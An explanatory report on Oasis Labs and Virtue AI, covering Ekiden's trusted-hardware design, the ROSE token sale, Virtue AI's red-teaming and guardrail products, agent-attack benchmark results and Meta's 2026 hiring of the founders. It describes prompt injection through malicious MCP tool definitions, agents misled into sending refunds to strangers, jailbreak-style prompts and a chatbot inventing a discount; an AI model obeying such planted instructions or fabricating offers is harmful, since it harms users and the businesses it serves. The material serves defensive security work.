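# Oasis Labs and Virtue AI: Dawn Song's companies and Berkeley RDI

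## What is Oasis Labs, and what did it build?

Dawn Song is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on computer security and has started several companies. She founded Oasis Labs in 2018. It builds privacy technology on a blockchain, a shared record of which many independent computers keep identical copies. In 2024 she co-founded Virtue AI, an AI security company. She also co-directs Berkeley RDI, the university's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence.

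Song earned her doctorate at Berkeley, taught at Carnegie Mellon from 2002 to 2007, and then returned to Berkeley, according to her 2019 USENIX speaker biography, *Dawn Song, Oasis Labs and University of California, Berkeley*. Her awards include a MacArthur Fellowship. The same biography lists two earlier security startups, of which Ensighta Security is the better documented. Song and her doctoral student Noah Johnson founded it to commercialize DroidBlaze, a Berkeley tool for checking the security of mobile apps, and the security company FireEye bought it in 2012, according to USENIX's biography of Johnson. Johnson later co-founded Oasis Labs.

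Menlo Security commercialized Berkeley technology, as Global University Venturing reported. It runs web pages on a remote server so that malware never reaches the user's machine. The evidence for Song's role in the company comes from her own biography. Fortune (2015) named Amir Ben-Efraim as co-founder and chief executive, and the company directory Employbl lists three founders, none of them Song.

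Some terms recur from here on:

- Oasis Network: the public blockchain that grew out of Oasis Labs' work, with its own token, ROSE.
- Smart contract: a program on a blockchain, which the computers that maintain the chain run.
- Trusted execution environment: a part of a processor that keeps data and code hidden from the machine's owner while they are in use.
- AI agent: an AI system that takes actions, such as calling software tools, and does not only produce text.
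- Red teaming: testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave.
- Guardrail: software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions as it runs, and blocks or flags those that break a policy.
- MCP server: a program that gives an AI agent access to an outside application through the Model Context Protocol.
- Conflict of interest: a situation in which a private financial stake could influence a researcher's professional judgment.
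- Conflict of commitment: a situation in which outside work competes with the time a professor owes the university.

### The Ekiden design

Smart contracts on an ordinary blockchain can't keep data secret, because every computer on the network reruns each contract to check the result and so has to see its inputs and stored data. The rerunning also makes computation very expensive. *Ekiden* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that in August 2017, adding two numbers a million times on Ethereum, the leading smart-contract blockchain, cost $26.55, roughly a hundred million times the price on Amazon's cloud.

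Their paper is the closest thing to a public blueprint for Oasis Labs. Five of its nine authors, including Song, list both UC Berkeley and Oasis Labs as affiliations. Its acknowledgments list support from the National Science Foundation, the defense research agency DARPA, and others.

Ekiden combines two technologies that make up for each other's weaknesses. A trusted execution environment keeps data secret and runs at nearly normal speed, but its owner can switch it off, and it has no reliable clock or storage of its own. A blockchain is slow and public, but it stays available and does not lose its records. Ekiden's "compute nodes" run the contracts inside trusted hardware, while separate "consensus nodes" maintain the blockchain and need no special hardware.

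What connects them is an attestation, a digital signature that the processor makes with a key known only to the hardware. It certifies that a particular program produced a particular output. Formally, a contract is a function:

(output, new state) = Contract(old state, input)

Every node on Ethereum evaluates that function, whereas in Ekiden a small number of compute nodes evaluate it (one in the experiments) and the consensus nodes only check the signature on the result.

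One of the test applications was a model that predicts heart disease from medical records. Cheng and colleagues trained it on a public research dataset, but suppose that a hospital wants to contribute real patients' records:

1. A compute node loads the contract into its trusted hardware. The contract obtains its keys from a committee of key-holding nodes, and the node posts to the chain a public key for encrypting inputs, together with a blank, encrypted model.
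2. The hospital encrypts its records with that public key and sends them to the compute node, whose owner sees only scrambled data.
3. The node fetches the current encrypted model from the chain and passes it, with the records, into the trusted hardware.
4. Inside, the contract gets the decryption keys from the committee, unlocks everything and trains the model. It adds random noise as it does so, a technique known as differential privacy, which limits what the finished model can reveal about any one patient.
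5. The contract encrypts the updated model, and the hardware signs it. Intel's attestation service confirms that the signature came from genuine hardware.
6. The consensus nodes check the proof. They also check that the update builds on the latest recorded state, by comparing a short fingerprint of the old state. If both checks pass, they record the encrypted model. The raw records need not go on the chain.
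7. The hospital receives its output.

The trusted hardware first sends the hospital an encrypted copy of the output, then releases the key only after it has proof that the blockchain accepted the update. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could collect an answer, rewind the hardware to an old state and ask again. Differential privacy protects patients only while the number of questions stays limited, and each rewind would reset the count.

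Each committee member holds only a share of a contract's long-term key, k. For each time period t, the members compute pieces that combine into a short-term key, H(t)^k, where H is a hash function, without anyone reassembling k. An attacker who breaks into one compute node therefore gets only a limited number of keys, which soon expire.

Cheng and colleagues measured 600 times the throughput of Ethereum, 400 times lower latency and 1,000 times lower cost for a simple token contract. The comparison uses Ethereum's published figures for March 2018, when the network ran on a slow proof-of-work protocol that it dropped in 2022. The prototype ran on four consensus nodes in Amazon's cloud, not on a public network, and had a single compute node with 8 gigabytes of memory. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain came from a faster underlying blockchain, and they expected longer delays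 with more consensus nodes. The cost figures for machine learning are perhaps more informative. Each call to train the model used about a thousandth of a cent of computing, and they considered such training prohibitively expensive on Ethereum.

### The 2018 token sale

Oasis Labs announced on July 9, 2018 that it had raised $45 million (Oasis Labs, 2018). De's article for the news site CoinDesk, *A16z Leads $45 Million Raise for Blockchain Startup Oasis Labs*, described the deal as a "private token pre-sale" led by a16z crypto, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency fund. Accel, Binance, Pantera, Polychain, Metastable, Foundation Capital, Electric Capital, DCVC and the Coinbase co-founder Fred Ehrsam also took part. More than 70 investors participated in total, according to SiliconANGLE's *Blockchain startup Oasis Labs raises $45M for ‘privacy-first’ cloud* (2018).

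In a token pre-sale, buyers pay now for units of a digital currency that a network will issue later. The units gain value if people want to use or hold them, but by themselves they carry no claim on the company that wrote the software. Shareholders, by contrast, own part of the company, so they have a claim on its profits and on the proceeds if it is sold, and usually a vote. A founder who sells tokens can therefore raise millions without giving up any ownership of the company.

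The company's own announcement did not mention tokens, and *Oasis Labs*, a profile on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle, lists the money as a "Series A", the usual name for an early sale of shares. But the network's documentation supports CoinDesk's account. Oasis' *Token Metrics and Distribution* describes tokens "sold directly to backers" before launch, mostly in 2018, and total fundraising of over $45 million between 2018 and 2020. Whether some backers also received shares in Oasis Labs is not public.

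### The company, the network and the foundation

Three things share the Oasis name. Oasis Labs is a private company with its own products and customers. The Oasis Protocol Foundation holds an endowment of tokens, funds grants and sets the project's strategy. The Oasis Network is the blockchain, which no single organization owns. Independent operators called validators run it and vote in proportion to their stake, which is the ROSE tokens they and their supporters have locked up as a deposit. Validators holding more than two thirds of the committee's stake must sign each block of transactions.

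The network went live on November 18, 2020, with more than 70 independent validators, Oasis reported at the time. Oasis's published launch conditions said that neither Oasis Labs nor the foundation would run a validator. The foundation still has influence, because it lends its stake to validators it chooses to support.

ROSE pays transaction fees and serves as the staking deposit. The supply can never exceed 10 billion. CoinGecko's *Oasis Network (ROSE) Tokenomics* gives the initial allocation:

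| Recipient | Share of ROSE |
|---|---|
| Staking rewards | 23.5% |
| Backers | 23% |
| Core contributors | 20% |
| Community and ecosystem | 18.5% |
| Foundation endowment | 10% |
| Strategic partners and reserve | 5% |

The network's funders and builders thus received 43% between them. The published breakdown does not name individual holders. Members of the public could get tokens through CoinList, which distributed ROSE after the launch, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CoinList Facilitates Oasis Network’s Digital Asset Distribution of Rose Token*.

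If the backers' 2.3 billion tokens account for the whole $45 million, they paid an average of about two cents per token. On September 1, 2026, a token traded at $0.0061, less than a third of that price, according to Jones (2026) in *Oasis Network (ROSE) Price Hits $0.0061 on Exchanges*. All the ROSE in circulation was worth about $48 million. Backers who sold earlier may have done much better or worse.

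### Parcel and the Meta project

Oasis Labs' main product for outside developers was Parcel, a commercial version of the Ekiden idea. It was a toolkit for storing sensitive data and controlling who could compute on it. A developer uploaded a dataset and attached access rules. Analysts then ran their jobs inside trusted hardware, and a distributed ledger logged every change to the data, according to *Oasis Labs*, a description by DCVC, one of the company's investors.

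The best-documented customer is Nebula Genomics, a genetic sequencing company. In October 2020 it adopted Parcel so that its customers could control who used their genome data, according to Pennic's *Nebula Gives Users Ownership Of Their Personal Genomic Data with Oasis Integration* (2020). The Block's *Blockchain startup Oasis Labs partners with Nebula Genomics* covered the same deal. CFI.co's *Dawn of a New Age in Data Control* (2022), a friendly magazine profile, reports that Stanford's medical center worked with Oasis on letting patients share retinal data with researchers. The evidence for a 2022 identity-checking partnership with the credit bureau Equifax is thinner still, consisting of a line in Welcome to the Jungle's profile. None of these accounts gives usage figures or revenue.

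Oasis Labs' largest named partner was Meta, which wanted to know whether its AI models treated Instagram users of different races equally. Meta did not hold data on users' race, and many people would not want it to. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) describes the method the two companies developed. It uses secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together while each sees only meaningless fragments of the data. The project did not depend on a blockchain or trusted hardware.

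An outside survey company asked Instagram users in the United States to volunteer their race or ethnicity. It stored each answer under a random number instead of an account name, and split the answer into fragments that add up to the original. The number 1 might become 57, −80 and 24. Each fragment went to a different institution, including Northeastern University, Texas Southern University and the University of Central Florida. Meta knew which account matched which random number but never saw the answers. To test a model, Meta sent the institutions the model's encrypted scores. They computed the total for a demographic group, added noise and returned only the result.

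The privacy claim holds as long as the institutions do not pool their fragments. Unlike Ekiden, which relies on trust in a chip, the system relies on trust in several organizations. Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI* describes the system as working at the scale of millions of users. Meta's account dates from the start of the survey and contains no fairness results.

### The hardware objection

The main technical objection to the Oasis approach is that researchers keep breaking trusted hardware. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that Intel's version, SGX, leaked data through side channels, which are indirect clues such as patterns of memory use. They left most of the defense to application developers. They also assumed that an attacker could read the secrets of a small fraction of the machines, and used short-lived keys to try to limit the damage.

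In 2025 researchers published three more attacks: Battering RAM, Wiretap and TEE.fail. In each, someone with physical access places a device between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the first two worked on an older generation of Intel server chips and that the third extended the method to newer ones. Intel regards such tampering as outside what its memory encryption is meant to prevent, according to the security firm Hacken.

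That position is reasonable for a cloud provider that guards its machines, but much less reassuring for a public blockchain, where the person with physical access to a machine may be the stranger the hardware is supposed to keep out.

Oasis replied that Battering RAM and Wiretap did not affect its network, while rivals such as Phala and Secret had to make emergency upgrades. The network's most sensitive parts, the key manager and the confidential contract system Sapphire, run on the first version of SGX, which encrypts memory differently from later versions. An attacker who broke the hardware would still need a governance vote to join the key committee, and validator status and a stake of five million ROSE to run Sapphire. The network also changes its keys regularly and can ban processors with known flaws.

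This is a good answer to those attacks, and it closely follows the 2018 design. But Cheng and colleagues were already describing leaks in the first version of SGX in 2018, so that version avoids these particular attacks without being secure in general. The stake requirement has also become cheap to meet, since five million ROSE cost about $30,500 at the September 2026 price.

### Oasis in 2026

The network still runs on a small scale. Applications on Sapphire held less than $1 million, according to a 2026 profile by the crypto news site Yellow. In Oasis' *New Chapter*, the project announced that it would stop concentrating on infrastructure and build applications itself, starting with a private trading service called Privana. The post describes Privana as live. In messages collected in CommunityOne's *Oasis Network Community*, however, the project offered users a waiting list in the spring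 and said in the fall that Privana was still in internal testing.

The network's main offering for AI is ROFL, short for "runtime off-chain logic". It runs ordinary programs inside trusted hardware and uses the blockchain to verify them, and Oasis suggests it to developers for AI agents and private chatbots. Oasis reports that the foundation has built a trading agent, WT3, on ROFL and that a company called Flashback Labs is using it to train AI on data that users own. In January 2026 the network added support for ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for identifying AI agents and recording their reputations, according to CommunityOne's *Oasis January 2026 Month in Review* (2026). Trusted hardware can prove only that a given program ran unaltered, which helps a user who fears tampering but does not stop an agent from behaving badly on its own. Oasis did not discuss ROFL in its reply to the 2025 attacks.

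Oasis Labs' website was online in January 2026. In March, *Oasis Labs*, a page on the job board of the investor Foundation Capital, listed the company as having 11 to 50 people and no relevant openings. Neither shows that the company is still doing business. The *New Chapter* post doesn't name Oasis Labs or Song.

Her present role is just as unclear. CFI.co called her chief executive in August 2022 and appears to be the latest dated source to do so. Meta had called her "Founder" a month earlier. CryptoSlate's *Dawn Song* still lists her as chief executive but is undated. The World Economic Forum's *Dawn Song*, a more recent biography, describes her as a Berkeley professor and co-director of RDI.

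## What did Virtue AI sell, and what research was it based on?

Virtue AI sold software that tests AI systems for weaknesses and then monitors them in use. One case its founders had in mind was Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer about a bereavement discount that did not exist and left the airline legally obliged to offer it, according to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure*. Song and three other professors started the company in 2024. Meta hired three of them about two years later, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), and Fortinet then bought the company.

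### Founders and money

Bo Li, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Chicago, was chief executive. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford was chief responsible AI officer, and Carlos Guestrin, also of Stanford, was chief scientist. Song was a board director with no executive title, according to *Virtue AI*, a profile of the company by its investor Lightspeed.

In April 2025 Virtue AI announced that it had raised $30 million across a seed round and a Series A. Walden Catalyst Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners were the lead investors. The other backers were Factory, Osage University Partners, Prosperity7 (a Saudi Aramco fund, according to Enterprise Security Tech) and individual investors Lip-Bu Tan, Amarjit Gill and Chris Ré of Stanford. Tan, who had just become chief executive of Intel, was also founding managing partner of Walden Catalyst. Virtue AI had 20 employees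 at the time, and Li hoped to reach about 50 within the year.

Some startup databases put the total raised at about $60 million. No later round appears to have been announced, and the company's January 2026 product release, *Virtue AI introduces first end-to-end security platform for enterprise AI agents*, still cited $30 million. The databases probably counted the April 2025 money twice, once as a seed round and once as a Series A, which would give exactly $60 million.

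### DecodingTrust

The company's marketing leaned heavily on one piece of academic work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the 19 authors worked at Illinois, Stanford or Berkeley. Li, Song and Koyejo were among them, and Guestrin was not. They measured eight dimensions of trustworthiness:

- Toxicity: how likely the model is to produce abusive text.
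- Stereotype bias: whether it agrees with stereotyped statements about particular groups.
- Adversarial robustness: whether deliberate changes to a text's wording throw off its answers.
- Out-of-distribution robustness: how it copes with unfamiliar material, such as Shakespearean English or events after its training.
- Robustness to adversarial demonstrations: whether misleading worked examples in a prompt lead it astray.
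- Privacy: whether it reveals personal details from its training data or from earlier in a conversation.
- Machine ethics: whether it recognizes wrongdoing.
- Fairness: whether its performance differs between demographic groups.

GPT-4 usually beat GPT-3.5 on standard tests but did worse on prompts designed to make it ignore its rules. Both models had a less than 32% probability of producing toxic output on ordinary prompts, but almost 100% on hostile ones. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it followed instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. If so, a more capable model is not necessarily safer, and there is a case for adding a separate check around it.

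Both models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of research on trustworthy language models, counts the benchmark among the first broad evaluations of proprietary models and describes a 2024 successor, TrustLLM, that covered more than a dozen models. Virtue AI makes a stronger claim on its homepage, *One Security Solution for Your Entire AI Stack*, saying that the paper "defined AI risk assessment".

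### The products

VirtueRed automates red teaming by running a library of attack programs against a model or application, sorting the failures into categories such as privacy leaks and made-up facts, and reporting them to the customer's security team. Human testers are expensive, and their findings become outdated whenever a developer updates the model. At launch, VirtueRed had more than 100 attack programs and 320 risk categories, according to SecurityWeek's *Virtue AI Attracts $30M Investment to Address Critical AI Deployment Risks*.

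VirtueGuard works while the system is running. It is a family of classifiers, models that only label content as safe or unsafe. A developer can use them to screen what users send to the main model, what the model answers, or both. Together AI's *VirtueGuard* (2025), a post by a cloud company that offered the product, gives the example of a user who asks for a phishing email in a bank's name. VirtueGuard returns a flag, the categories the request falls under, a confidence score and a short explanation, and the application can then refuse. VirtueGuard had versions for text, images, audio, video and computer code. A third product, VirtueAgent, turned a company's policies and applicable regulations into requirements for the other tools.

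Those products mostly dealt with what a model writes. AI agents can also move money or delete files, and Virtue AI released AgentSuite for them on January 29, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Virtue AI debuts AgentSuite platform to help enterprises secure AI agents* (2026) explains two of its parts. The first, MCPGuard, scans MCP servers. Every MCP server comes with a tool definition, which describes for agents what the outside application does and how to use it. Agents read these descriptions like any other text, so a malicious one can contain instructions of its own. MCPGuard looks for such instructions and checks the server's code for known flaws.

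Every request from an agent to a tool passes through the second part, the Unified Agent Gateway, which blocks requests that break the customer's security policy. A third component, ActionGuard, examines the sequence of an agent's actions, since a step that looks harmless alone may be suspicious after the one before it. The launch release described ActionGuard as alerting users to bad actions, but the company's later homepage describes it as blocking them. The difference matters to customers because an alert about a payment may arrive after the money has gone. Help Net Security's *Virtue AI AgentSuite enables enterprises to test and secure AI agents* reports that AgentSuite also controlled which staff and agents could use which tools, and kept a central log.

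Virtue AI launched Agent ForgingGround, a test environment for AI agents, in March 2026. For it, the company built from scratch more than 50 imitations of business software, including Salesforce, Gmail, PayPal and Databricks. Automated attackers target the agent there without putting live data at risk, and developers can rerun the same test after a fix, according to TechIntelPro's *Virtue AI Launches Agent ForgingGround for Enterprise-Scale AI Red-Teaming* (2026).

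### Testing agents in imitation software

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) is the best public account of this testing technology. The paper describes over 50 simulated environments in 14 domains, the same numbers that Virtue AI's homepage gives for its agent-testing product. Six of the 17 authors, including Li, Song and Koyejo, list Virtue AI as an affiliation. The work took 17 red-teaming specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months.

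Their benchmark has 6,682 tasks. Of these, 2,806 test whether the agent can do ordinary jobs. Another 1,998 test how it behaves when an outsider tampers with something it reads or uses while working for an honest user. In the remaining 1,878, the user is the attacker. A program then checks the simulated software to see what happened, such as whether a payment went out. This is more reliable than asking another AI model to judge the transcript.

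The attack success rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Agent software | Model | Outside attacker | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini-3-Pro | 55.7 | 47.9 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | 51.0 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6 | 38.6 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5 | 46.5 |
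| Claude Code | Sonnet-4.5 | 25.2 | 26.9 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7 | 28.9 |

GPT-5.2 appears twice in the table, and changing the software around it changed its results by 11 points in one column and 20 in the other. An agent's security also had little to do with how well it did ordinary tasks. Google's agent completed the most ordinary tasks, 87%, but was the easiest for an outsider to subvert.

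These percentages come from attacks that an automated attacker had refined, over up to ten rounds, until they worked on a stand-in agent such as OpenAI's software running GPT-5.1. They therefore do not estimate how often attacks succeed in everyday use, and the comparison may put OpenAI's agents at a slight disadvantage. When the researchers gave agents the harmful goals in plain words, almost all refused. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety instructions in an agent's prompt give limited protection and that agents need either outside guardrails, which Virtue AI was selling, or built-in limits on what they can execute.

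### Checking an agent's actions against rules

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), which Virtue AI helped fund, gives a detailed design for how such a guardrail might make decisions. ActionGuard does the same kind of job, though Virtue AI's descriptions of it do not mention ShieldAgent.

ShieldAgent starts with policy documents. A language model extracts individual rules from them and translates each into formal logic, and the system groups the rules by the action they govern. When an agent is about to act, ShieldAgent retrieves only the rules for that action. It gathers the facts it needs from the agent's history and checks each rule. Some rules matter more than others, and some are faulty, so each rule r has a learned weight θ_r. The system compares two possible worlds, one in which the agent acts and one in which it doesn't:

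P(world) = (1/Z) × exp(sum of θ_r over the rules that the world obeys)

Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The action goes ahead only if

P(act) − P(don't act) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the customer can set.

Suppose a store requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200, and the rule has a weight of 2. An agent is about to refund $800 without approval. Issuing the refund breaks the rule and scores exp(0) = 1, while withholding it follows the rule and scores exp(2) ≈ 7.4. Dividing each score by their sum gives probabilities of 0.12 for issuing the refund and 0.88 for withholding it. The difference is −0.76, so with a threshold of zero ShieldAgent stops the refund. If the refund were $80, the agent would comply with the rule whether or not it issued the refund, so both options would get 0.5, the difference would be zero, and the refund would go through.

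The researchers tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 recorded agent runs across six web environments. It judged 90.4% of cases correctly for one type of attack and 91.7% for the other, against 81.4% and 84.8% for an earlier system called GuardAgent. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs and identified 90.1% of the rules that agents had broken. It took 31 to 34 seconds per case, about half of GuardAgent's time but thousands of times longer than the 10 milliseconds Virtue AI advertised for its commercial guardrails. Those products must therefore do something much simpler when making a decision, and ShieldAgent's accuracy figures do not apply to them.

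### One refund, from test to log

The parts are easiest to understand together, in an invented example where an online shoe store wants an agent to handle refunds. Each part's role follows Virtue AI's descriptions.

1. **Testing.** Before launch, the store runs the agent in Agent ForgingGround, with imitation versions of its email and payment software. Automated attackers try to get it to pay refunds that the store's rules forbid, and a checker looks at whether any simulated money moved. The developers fix what failed and run the same tests again.
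2. **Tool scan.** MCPGuard reads the payment tool's definition and code, and finds no hidden instructions or known flaws.
3. **Gateway.** The agent is now live, and a customer asks for $80 back on a damaged pair of shoes. The agent looks up the order and sends a refund request to the payment tool. The request reaches the gateway first, which confirms that this agent may issue refunds and that the request meets the store's policy.
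4. **Action check.** ActionGuard looks at the steps so far. The agent found a real order, the amount matches the price, and the money is going back to the original card. The refund goes ahead.
5. **Audit log.** AgentSuite records the conversation, the order lookup and the payment request, so that the store can reconstruct the episode if someone disputes it.

If the agent has been misled and asks to send the $80 to a stranger's account, the gateway might let this through, because the agent has permission to issue refunds of that size. The action check has a better chance of catching it, since the destination does not match the order. If both fail, the store can use the log to find out what happened, but not to recover the money.

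### Speed, missed attacks and false alarms

By spring 2026 Virtue AI claimed on its homepage to offer response times under 10 milliseconds, support for more than 100 languages and coverage of more than 1,000 risk categories, up from over 90 languages and 320 categories in April 2025. The response time applies to the fast text version of VirtueGuard, which covers about a dozen kinds of harm, while the 1,000 categories belong to VirtueRed, which runs tests in advance.

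Speed is an advantage because a guardrail delays every request it screens, but a fast guardrail can still be inaccurate. A program that approved or blocked every request would be almost instant but useless. To judge a guardrail, a buyer also needs to know its recall, which is the share of harmful content it catches, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless content it blocks.

Together AI's post supplies part of this. It gives VirtueGuard a response time of 8 milliseconds, against more than 400 for large cloud providers, and a false positive rate of 0.058, against 0.235 for Amazon's guardrail. At that rate VirtueGuard would still block 58,000 of every million harmless requests. The post gives no recall figure. It reports an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

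F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

VirtueGuard scored 89%, Microsoft's Azure 81% and Amazon's Bedrock 76%. If half of the test items were harmful, VirtueGuard's two numbers would imply a recall of about 85%, meaning it would miss about 15 of every 100 harmful items. A different share of harmful items would imply a different recall, and the post does not identify the test.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of test, as research from Li's own group illustrates. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on a new benchmark of over 100,000 examples from more than 150 real policies in fields such as finance, law and education. Azure's F1 score was at most 21% in every area and zero in finance, while Bedrock's ranged from 28% to 80%. Kang and colleagues also found that guardrails tend to err on the side of letting harmful content through. VirtueGuard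 was not among the 19, although Li lists Virtue AI as an affiliation on the paper.

VirtueGuard is also absent from *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA. It used 7,232 prompts and reported misses, false alarms and delay separately, which is the kind of test VirtueGuard needs. The closest thing to outside confirmation is a quotation on Virtue AI's homepage, in which the chief executive of Emergence AI says the guardrails were 30 times faster than others the company had tried, but it comes with no data. No independent test of VirtueGuard's accuracy appears to be public.

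### The customers

Virtue AI named Uber and the workplace-search company Glean as customers in April 2025. Its January 2026 release listed the asset manager AllianceBernstein, NVIDIA, Uber, OpenAI, Zoom, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Virtue AI added Anthropic to the list when it launched Agent ForgingGround in March, though Together AI had already named Anthropic as a customer the previous summer.

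The strongest evidence of actual use comes from the technical documentation of ServiceNow, a business-software company on none of those lists. Its *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* states that ServiceNow uses VirtueGuard's fast text model, alongside OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, to detect offensive content and attempts to hijack its AI assistant. The card contains no accuracy figures.

Uber's case is also fairly clear, because a product manager there described working with Virtue AI on content-safety guardrails for Uber's generative AI applications. AllianceBernstein's chief AI officer co-wrote a case study with Li and Koyejo in September 2025 on trustworthy AI in finance. Glean's endorsement is vaguer, and Lightspeed invested in both Glean and Virtue AI. Glean's chief executive and AllianceBernstein's chief AI officer both credited the collaboration with helping them "stay ahead of emerging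 threats", so Virtue AI may well have supplied the wording.

The announcements name Zoom, NVIDIA and the AI labs but give no details. They quote nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and do not make clear whether those labs bought a guardrail, commissioned a round of red teaming or ran a small trial. The evidence for Microsoft is only slightly better. On the homepage, Zinan Lin, a senior researcher at Microsoft Research, praises the red-teaming platform, but Lin also co-wrote *DecodingTrust*.

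## What happened to Virtue AI in 2026?

In June 2026 Meta hired three of Virtue AI's four founders and some of their staff. In August Fortinet, a large cybersecurity company best known for its firewalls, bought Virtue AI. By early October Meta was letting go of the people it had hired from Virtue AI.

| 2026 | The people Meta hired | The company |
|---|---|---|
| June 25 | News breaks that Li, Song, Koyejo and other staff are joining Meta | Stays with its shareholders |
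| By August 9 | At Meta | Announces Sohaib Shaikh as chief executive |
| August 17 | At Meta | Fortinet announces the purchase |
| October 2 | Meta confirms that it is letting them go | Belongs to Fortinet |

### The move to Meta

Axios first reported on June 25, after seeing an internal Meta post, that the group was joining Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's most advanced AI. Li and Song would report to Nat Friedman, one of the division's executives, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who ran FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. Song's title was vice president of AI research, according to *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin. Meta did not disclose the terms, and Axios did not say how many other staff were joining.

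Meta explained the hiring in its post by saying that it was shipping AI products to billions of people and building more capable agents, so keeping them safe was "foundational". Axios also saw the hiring as a response to Anthropic releasing and then pulling back its latest models, and to AI companies paying more attention to the security of agents. Meta had made a similar deal in March, when it hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a startup that helped people build agents.

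The Chinese technology site Leiphone published a longer account of the deal on July 14. According to Leiphone, Meta was first a partner and customer of Virtue AI, and used its products for some time before becoming interested in the people who made them. Virtue AI's published customer lists don't include Meta, so this part of the account relies on Leiphone's reporting.

Meta's work on personalized agents persuaded Li's team, according to Leiphone. These agents would learn a user's preferences and carry out tasks for them. A security team inside Meta could build protections into products with billions of users. Li's team also worried about their freedom to do research, whether they could stay together, what would happen to the product, and what they owed existing customers. Their main concern was whether they would influence Meta's core systems or have only a marginal role. Other companies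 had also shown interest, but Leiphone does not name them.

The article is a sympathetic portrait of Li and quotes no one from Meta or the customers. Still, the doubts are believable, and some proved justified within two months, by which time the product's designers worked for a different company from the one that owned it.

Leiphone calls the deal an acquisition but says it was closer in form to buying a team. Axios described it as the hiring of a team "as opposed to an entire company". The sale to Fortinet supports Axios's description, because Virtue AI's shareholders could hardly have sold the company in August if Meta had bought it in June.

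### Hiring a team without buying the company

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer pays the shareholders and gets the whole company, including its code, contracts, debts and most of its employees. In a deal like Meta's, the buyer hires selected people from the startup, which continues to exist with the same shareholders, code and customer contracts. Such a deal can be quicker than an acquisition, and the buyer avoids products and obligations it does not want.

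A company that hires a startup's staff often pays the startup as well. Departing engineers know things that belong to their old employer, and investors may object if a larger company hires the staff and leaves them with what remains of the startup. The buyer may therefore pay for a license to the startup's technology, or for a promise not to sue. Cooley (2026), the law firm that advised Virtue AI on the Fortinet sale, reports that it had also represented the company "in its acqui-hire by Meta". A startup has little need for a law firm when its employees simply accept jobs elsewhere, so Meta probably negotiated with Virtue AI itself. Whether Meta paid the company anything is not public.

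Salaries and signing bonuses go to the people who leave, so investors can recover money only from payments to the company. Venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before holders of ordinary shares, such as employees, receive anything. Suppose investors have put $30 million into a startup. A large company hires the founders and pays the startup $10 million, and another buyer later pays $15 million for what remains. The investors take the whole $25 million and still lose $5 million, while the employees get nothing for their shares. If the two payments totaled $45 million, the investors could recover their $30 million and leave $15 million for everyone else.

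Virtue AI's investors had also put in $30 million. Cooley lists only a seed round and a Series A among the financings it handled for the company, which is further evidence against the $60 million figure reported in some startup databases. The other figures in the example are invented, and the real ones are not public.

Customers keep their contracts but may lose the people who understood the product best. That is a particular problem in security, where attackers keep finding new methods, so a library of test attacks goes out of date unless someone keeps adding to it.

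Virtue AI's customers also had reason to worry about confidentiality. The company had assessed models and agents for leading AI labs, according to Leiphone, and its publicly named customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all competitors of Meta. Some of Meta's new hires may have tested customers' models and would then know something about their weaknesses. Confidentiality agreements normally still bind people after they change jobs, but a customer cannot easily check whether former staff are complying. No customer appears to have complained publicly, and there appears to be no public report of one leaving.

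The remaining staff have to run the business without its founders, and the value of any shares they own depends largely on whether someone buys the rest of the company. Virtue AI's change of leadership and its sale are both on record, but there is no record of how many employees stayed or what they received for their shares.

### A new chief executive

Virtue AI named its head of sales, Sohaib Shaikh, as chief executive in *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward*. The announcement is undated, but the security trade site asmag.com had published it by August 9, before the sale to Fortinet became public. In it, the company confirmed that Li and Koyejo were leaving but did not mention Meta.

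Shaikh had joined in April 2026, after more than eight years at the enterprise AI company C3 AI. Daniel Le, who stayed on as chief financial and operating officer, had come from the data-software company dbt Labs early that year. Two recent hires, one from sales and one from finance, now ran a company that four professors had founded on their own research. They had the experience to keep selling a finished product or prepare the business for a buyer. Developing new defenses would depend on whichever researchers and engineers remained, and the announcement named none of them.

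The company also claimed growth of 600% in a year but did not specify in the announcement what had grown. It could have been revenue, signed contracts or the number of customers. Fast growth is also easier from a small base, so the company could still have been very small. Annual sales that rose from $300,000 to $2.1 million, for example, would have grown by 600%.

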